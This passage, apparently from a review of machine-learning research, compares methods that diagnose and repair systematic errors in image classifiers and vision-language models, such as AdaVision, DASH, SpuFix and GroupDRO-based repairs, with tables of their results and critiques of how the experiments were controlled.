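|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

AdaVision's descriptions also predicted the ResNet-50's errors better than Domino's did, even though AdaVision's users had looked only for failures of ViT-H/14 and Domino had analysed each classifier separately. These averages leave out the 62 per cent of Domino's captions from one captioning method, and the 33 per cent from the other, that made no sense or did not mention the right object. Even a sensible caption could miss the cause of the errors. One described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10 per cent of new photographs that matched it.

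The comparison favours AdaVision in one respect, because its users had tested their ideas on LAION-5B, the source of the new photographs, while Domino had only the ImageNet validation set, on which ViT-H/14 makes few errors. But AdaVision's advantage does not depend entirely on LAION-5B. When the researchers collected photographs of its topics from Google Image Search, ViT-H/14 still got 23 per cent of them wrong, compared with 27 per cent of a fresh set from LAION-5B.

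DASH's results are harder to treat as predictions, because its clusters contain only photographs that fooled the model. The bead cluster shows that PaliGemma has often mistaken beads for a leopard, but not how likely PaliGemma is to make that mistake on a new photograph of beads.

### Subtracting a feature from the score

The most direct way to act on a diagnosis is to stop the named feature from counting. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. Their component analysis splits the score $f_k(x)$ for class $k$ into a constant and a sum of contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$, one for each component $l$. A person looked at ten components for each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and marked those that showed something other than the object. After a second person had checked them, 322 components in 233 classes remained. The repair, SpuFix,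 subtracts their positive contributions:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of marked components for the class. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a bird feeder gets a score of 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4 of the 9. SpuFix removes those 4 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier predicts "bee". If a photograph of a real hummingbird at the feeder has a hummingbird score of 14, the score falls to 10 and the prediction is still "hummingbird".

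Neuhaus and colleagues found the components in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To repair a different classifier, they looked for the direction in its features that varied most closely with each marked component over the training images of the class. They then tested the repair on Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show a misleading feature without the object. The table gives the probability that a classifier is more confident in the class for a real example than for one of these photographs, averaged over 100 classes. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

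| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy, before and after (%) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4, 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Another adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.9, 57.2 | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8, 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1, 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0, 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
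| EVA-G | 89.8, 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

SpuFix passes the second and third tests, but the improvement is large only for the two adversarially trained networks. Part of the first network's gain was to be expected, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test photographs by ranking images on the same contributions that SpuFix subtracts from that network. The gains for the other classifiers are better evidence, but most of them are small. Neuhaus and colleagues did not consider the 0.6-point loss of accuracy a real drawback. In classes such as "puck", the object is often outside the cropped test image, so the network had sometimes been right only because of the surroundings.

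More training data helped more than SpuFix did. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with thousands of additional classes, including bird feeders and flags. Training ConvNeXt-L on it first raised the score from 0.803 to 0.910, while SpuFix alone raised it to 0.819. This is probably because a network trained to distinguish bird feeders from hummingbirds can no longer rely on a feeder alone to identify the bird. But the larger dataset differs in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra classes caused the gain.

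### Training on the photographs that were found

AdaVision's developers fine-tuned ViT-H/14 by training the finished model a little further on 600 new photographs, 20 from each of the 30 topics. To see how much any extra training would help, they fine-tuned a second copy on 600 ordinary photographs of the same six classes from LAION-5B.

| Test photographs | Before (%) | After ordinary photographs (%) | After AdaVision's photographs (%) |
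|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the topics, LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| New photographs of the topics, Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five unusual test sets, the six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Five unusual test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

On new photographs from LAION-5B, training on AdaVision's photographs raised accuracy by 18.6 points, while training the second copy on ordinary photographs raised it by 9.9. Knowing the failures therefore accounted for 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Ordinary photographs removed about a third of the errors, and AdaVision's removed about two thirds.

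The control topics are a careful version of the third test. ViT-H/14 often labelled lemons next to tea "consommé", and fine-tuning could have corrected this by making the model less likely to recognize consommé at all. The developers therefore tested the fine-tuned model on photographs of consommé and on 18 other topics chosen in the same way, and found no loss in performance. This is the best-controlled repair result for a natural diagnosis, although it covers six classes, one large model and one round of testing. The developers warned that smaller models may lose more of what they had learned, and that errors in captioning or object detection take more work to repair because marking an output as wrong does not supply a correct caption or box.

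Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on a much larger scale. For each of DASH's 380 objects, they used 200 photographs in which the model had wrongly reported the object, with the answer "No", and 400 photographs that contained the object, with the answer "Yes". They held out one whole cluster per object for testing. If beads and spotted fabric both led PaliGemma to report a leopard, they might train it on the beads and test it on the fabric.

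Their first attempt made the model answer "no" too often. It did so correctly for 77.7 per cent of the photographs in the held-out clusters, but it recognized only 56.6 per cent of the objects in photographs from Objects365, down from 69.0 per cent. Augustin and colleagues suspected that the positive examples were the cause, because they came from the web and showed the objects prominently, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. In a second attempt, they replaced the positive examples for those objects with photographs from Objects365's own training set.

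| Measure | Original PaliGemma | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "no" on held-out clusters (%) | 0.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 |
| Objects recognized, Objects365 (%) | 69.0 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| Objects recognized, three datasets (%) | 81.1 | 76.0 | 85.1 |
| AMBER, questions about existence (%) | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| R-Bench (%) | 79.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| DASH-B (%) | 56.4 | not reported | 68.0 |
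| POPE (%) | 87.2 | not reported | 86.4 |

The second attempt raised the model's scores on DASH-B and on two other hallucination tests, AMBER and R-Bench. Its score on POPE fell by 0.8 points, but wrong labels in POPE make a difference of that size hard to interpret. The model also did slightly worse on unrelated tasks, as its average captioning score fell from 101.0 to 99.2 and its average accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 69.5 per cent. Augustin and colleagues expected some loss from training on a single task and recommended mixing DASH's photographs with other training data.

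The size of the improvement on DASH-B depends on which of the paper's two baselines is right. If it is 56.4 per cent, the gain is 11.6 points, and recognition of objects that are present rises from 86.4 to 90.0 per cent. If it is 62.0 per cent, the gain is only 6 points, and recognition falls from 97.7 to 90.0 per cent. In either case, correct answers for absent objects rise substantially, from 26.4 to 45.9 per cent, but the repaired model still reports the object in more than half of the photographs that don't contain it.

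The rise on the held-out clusters also overstates the improvement. The original score is zero because DASH selected photographs that the model got wrong, so almost any change to the model would correct some of them. Rewording the question was enough to make PaliGemma answer "no" to 28 per cent of DASH's photographs on average. Augustin and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the original. Comparing them with a copy of PaliGemma fine-tuned on randomly chosen photographs without the objects would have shown how much the failure photographs themselves contributed, as the 600 ordinary photographs did for AdaVision.

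### Repairs that start from slices

A slice can guide a repair by identifying which training images should get more weight. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a GH-ESD slice of bicycles partly hidden by a person. They used the VLM to find likely examples among the 3,252 COCO training photographs that contain bicycles. They then fine-tuned a detector on all 3,252, grouping its errors by the kind of object and by whether the photograph probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the detector on the same photographs without the groups.

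Average precision is a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. For bicycles it was 27.2 before the repair, 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.6 after fine-tuning with the groups. The slice seems to account for most of the improvement, but the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was five times as high in the run with the groups as in the ordinary run.

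The method they used, GroupDRO, is meant to give more weight to groups on which the model keeps doing badly. After each batch, it multiplies the weight $q_u$ of group $u$ by a factor that depends on the group's loss $L_u$, and then rescales all the weights:

$$q_u \leftarrow q_u\, e^{\eta L_u}, \qquad \eta = 10^{-5}$$

With 16 photographs per batch, ten epochs come to about 2,000 batches. A group whose loss stayed 1 higher than another's throughout would end up with a weight only about 2 per cent higher, which can hardly explain a gain of five points. The groups could still have helped, because each started with equal weight however few examples it had, but the higher learning rate is just as plausible an explanation. The results also cover bicycles in general, so they don't show how much detection of hidden bicycles improved, or whether detection of other objects got worse.

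Zhang and colleagues also repaired classifiers for Waterbirds and CelebA by retraining the last layer on the images that fitted the discovered slices best and least. They then measured each repaired classifier's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. On Waterbirds, this accuracy was between 88.9 and 90.4 per cent for repairs based on GH-ESD, Domino, FACTS and a fourth method, LADDER, and the differences were within the variation between runs. On CelebA, it was 88.2 per cent with GH-ESD, 82.7 with Domino and only 60.0 with FACTS. The comparison does not include the classifiers before repair, so it can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how much any of them helped.

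These results suggest that a method can be good at finding slices but not much help in repairing the model. Domino and FACTS had the same precision-at-10 on CelebA, 0.90, but the repairs based on them differed by 23 points. LADDER had a lower precision, 0.85, and reached 87.8 per cent, although it used its own repair procedure, with a separate classifier for each slice. The precision figures for the older methods come from their original papers, so the link between precision and repair could be weaker here than it would be in a single experiment.

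CB-SLICE can at least suggest which kind of change to try. In one slice of the digit-adding task, the model had misread a 3 as a 2, which suggests adding more varied examples of handwritten 3s. In another, it had read two 1s correctly but added them wrongly. Most pairs of 1s in the training data were red and these were not, so the remedy would be to add more pairs in other colours. Konforti and colleagues left connecting their method to repairs for future work.

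### Adversarial training

The established remedy for synthetic attacks is adversarial training. At each step, the computer searches a permitted set of small changes $\Delta(x)$ for the change $\delta$ to a training image that most increases the model's error $J$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} J(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

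An adversarially trained model resists adversarial changes to images but is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues' two adversarially trained ResNet-50s classified about 57 and 58 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

There is little reason to expect adversarial training to correct natural failures. It discourages a network from using faint patterns that a small change to the pixels can reverse, but no small change will hide a large object like a bird feeder. Ilyas and colleagues would call the feeder a robustly useful feature for recognizing hummingbirds, so adversarial training may leave the network relying on it as much as before, or more.

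The few measurements available are consistent with this, though they concern older networks. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 did slightly worse than the ordinary one. On Spurious ImageNet, the two adversarially trained networks had the lowest scores in Neuhaus and colleagues' main comparison. But that comparison included no ordinary ResNet-50, and the misleading features came from one of the two networks, so it can't show that adversarial training increased the networks' reliance on such features.

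Adversarial training helped with the diagnosis. Neuhaus and colleagues needed visualizations that a person could interpret, and those from an ordinary network would have been meaningless noise. The misleading features they found with an adversarially trained network also fooled ordinary classifiers.

Casper and colleagues proposed using SNAFUE's natural patches for adversarial training or to guide direct edits to a network, but left both to future work. A lower success rate for new patches would not be enough to show that the repair had worked, because a network trained on photocopiers with cats pasted over them might learn to ignore small squares with sharp edges. It would then resist the attack but might still misclassify a photo of a real cat sitting on a photocopier.

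None of these repair experiments trains the same model on natural and on synthetic failures, which would most directly test whether natural ones are more useful. Such a test would be fairly easy to set up with DASH's optimized pictures, which served only as search queries. One copy of PaliGemma could train on those pictures and another on an equal number of retrieved photographs, with the same positive examples for both. To show that natural failures are more useful, the second copy would have to do better on photographs that neither search had selected, because a test on photographs DASH retrieved would favour it.

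### Errors that nobody has named

Repairing a list of known failures may leave all the others in place. SpuFix shows this most clearly, since any component that nobody marked as spurious still contributes fully to the score. Augustin and colleagues acknowledged that DASH cannot find every systematic hallucination, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete. If a model has thousands of such flaws, a developer could correct hundreds and hardly change how often users encounter one.

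Supporters of retrieval can reply that a model trained on many examples of a failure generalizes beyond them. Augustin and colleagues' results on held-out clusters support this, since the model from the second attempt answered correctly for 57.6 per cent of photographs unlike those it had trained on, and also recognized more of the objects that were present. DASH-B is also a demanding test, because its photographs had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, whereas the training set contained only photographs for which both models had correctly answered "no".

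However, the held-out clusters cover the same 380 objects as the training photographs. PaliGemma may have learned what a leopard looks like without becoming more accurate on objects outside the list. AMBER and R-Bench are better tests of this, because Augustin and colleagues did not build them from DASH's photographs. The second attempt removed about a third of the errors on AMBER's existence questions, but on R-Bench the error rate fell only from 20.1 to 19.8 per cent.

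AdaVision's results show a similar limit. On the five unusual test sets, which include ImageNet-A, training on its photographs raised accuracy for the six repaired classes by 6 points, while training on ordinary photographs raised it by 4.1. Across all the classes in those sets, AdaVision's photographs raised accuracy by 0.2 points more than ordinary ones did. The benefit therefore extended to new pictures of the same objects, but barely to other objects.

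Running DASH again on the repaired PaliGemma would test the objection more directly than any fixed benchmark. A developer could use the same number of queries and compare the failures found for the 380 objects and for a new list. AdaVision's developers suggested that several rounds of testing and fine-tuning might work better than the single round they tried.
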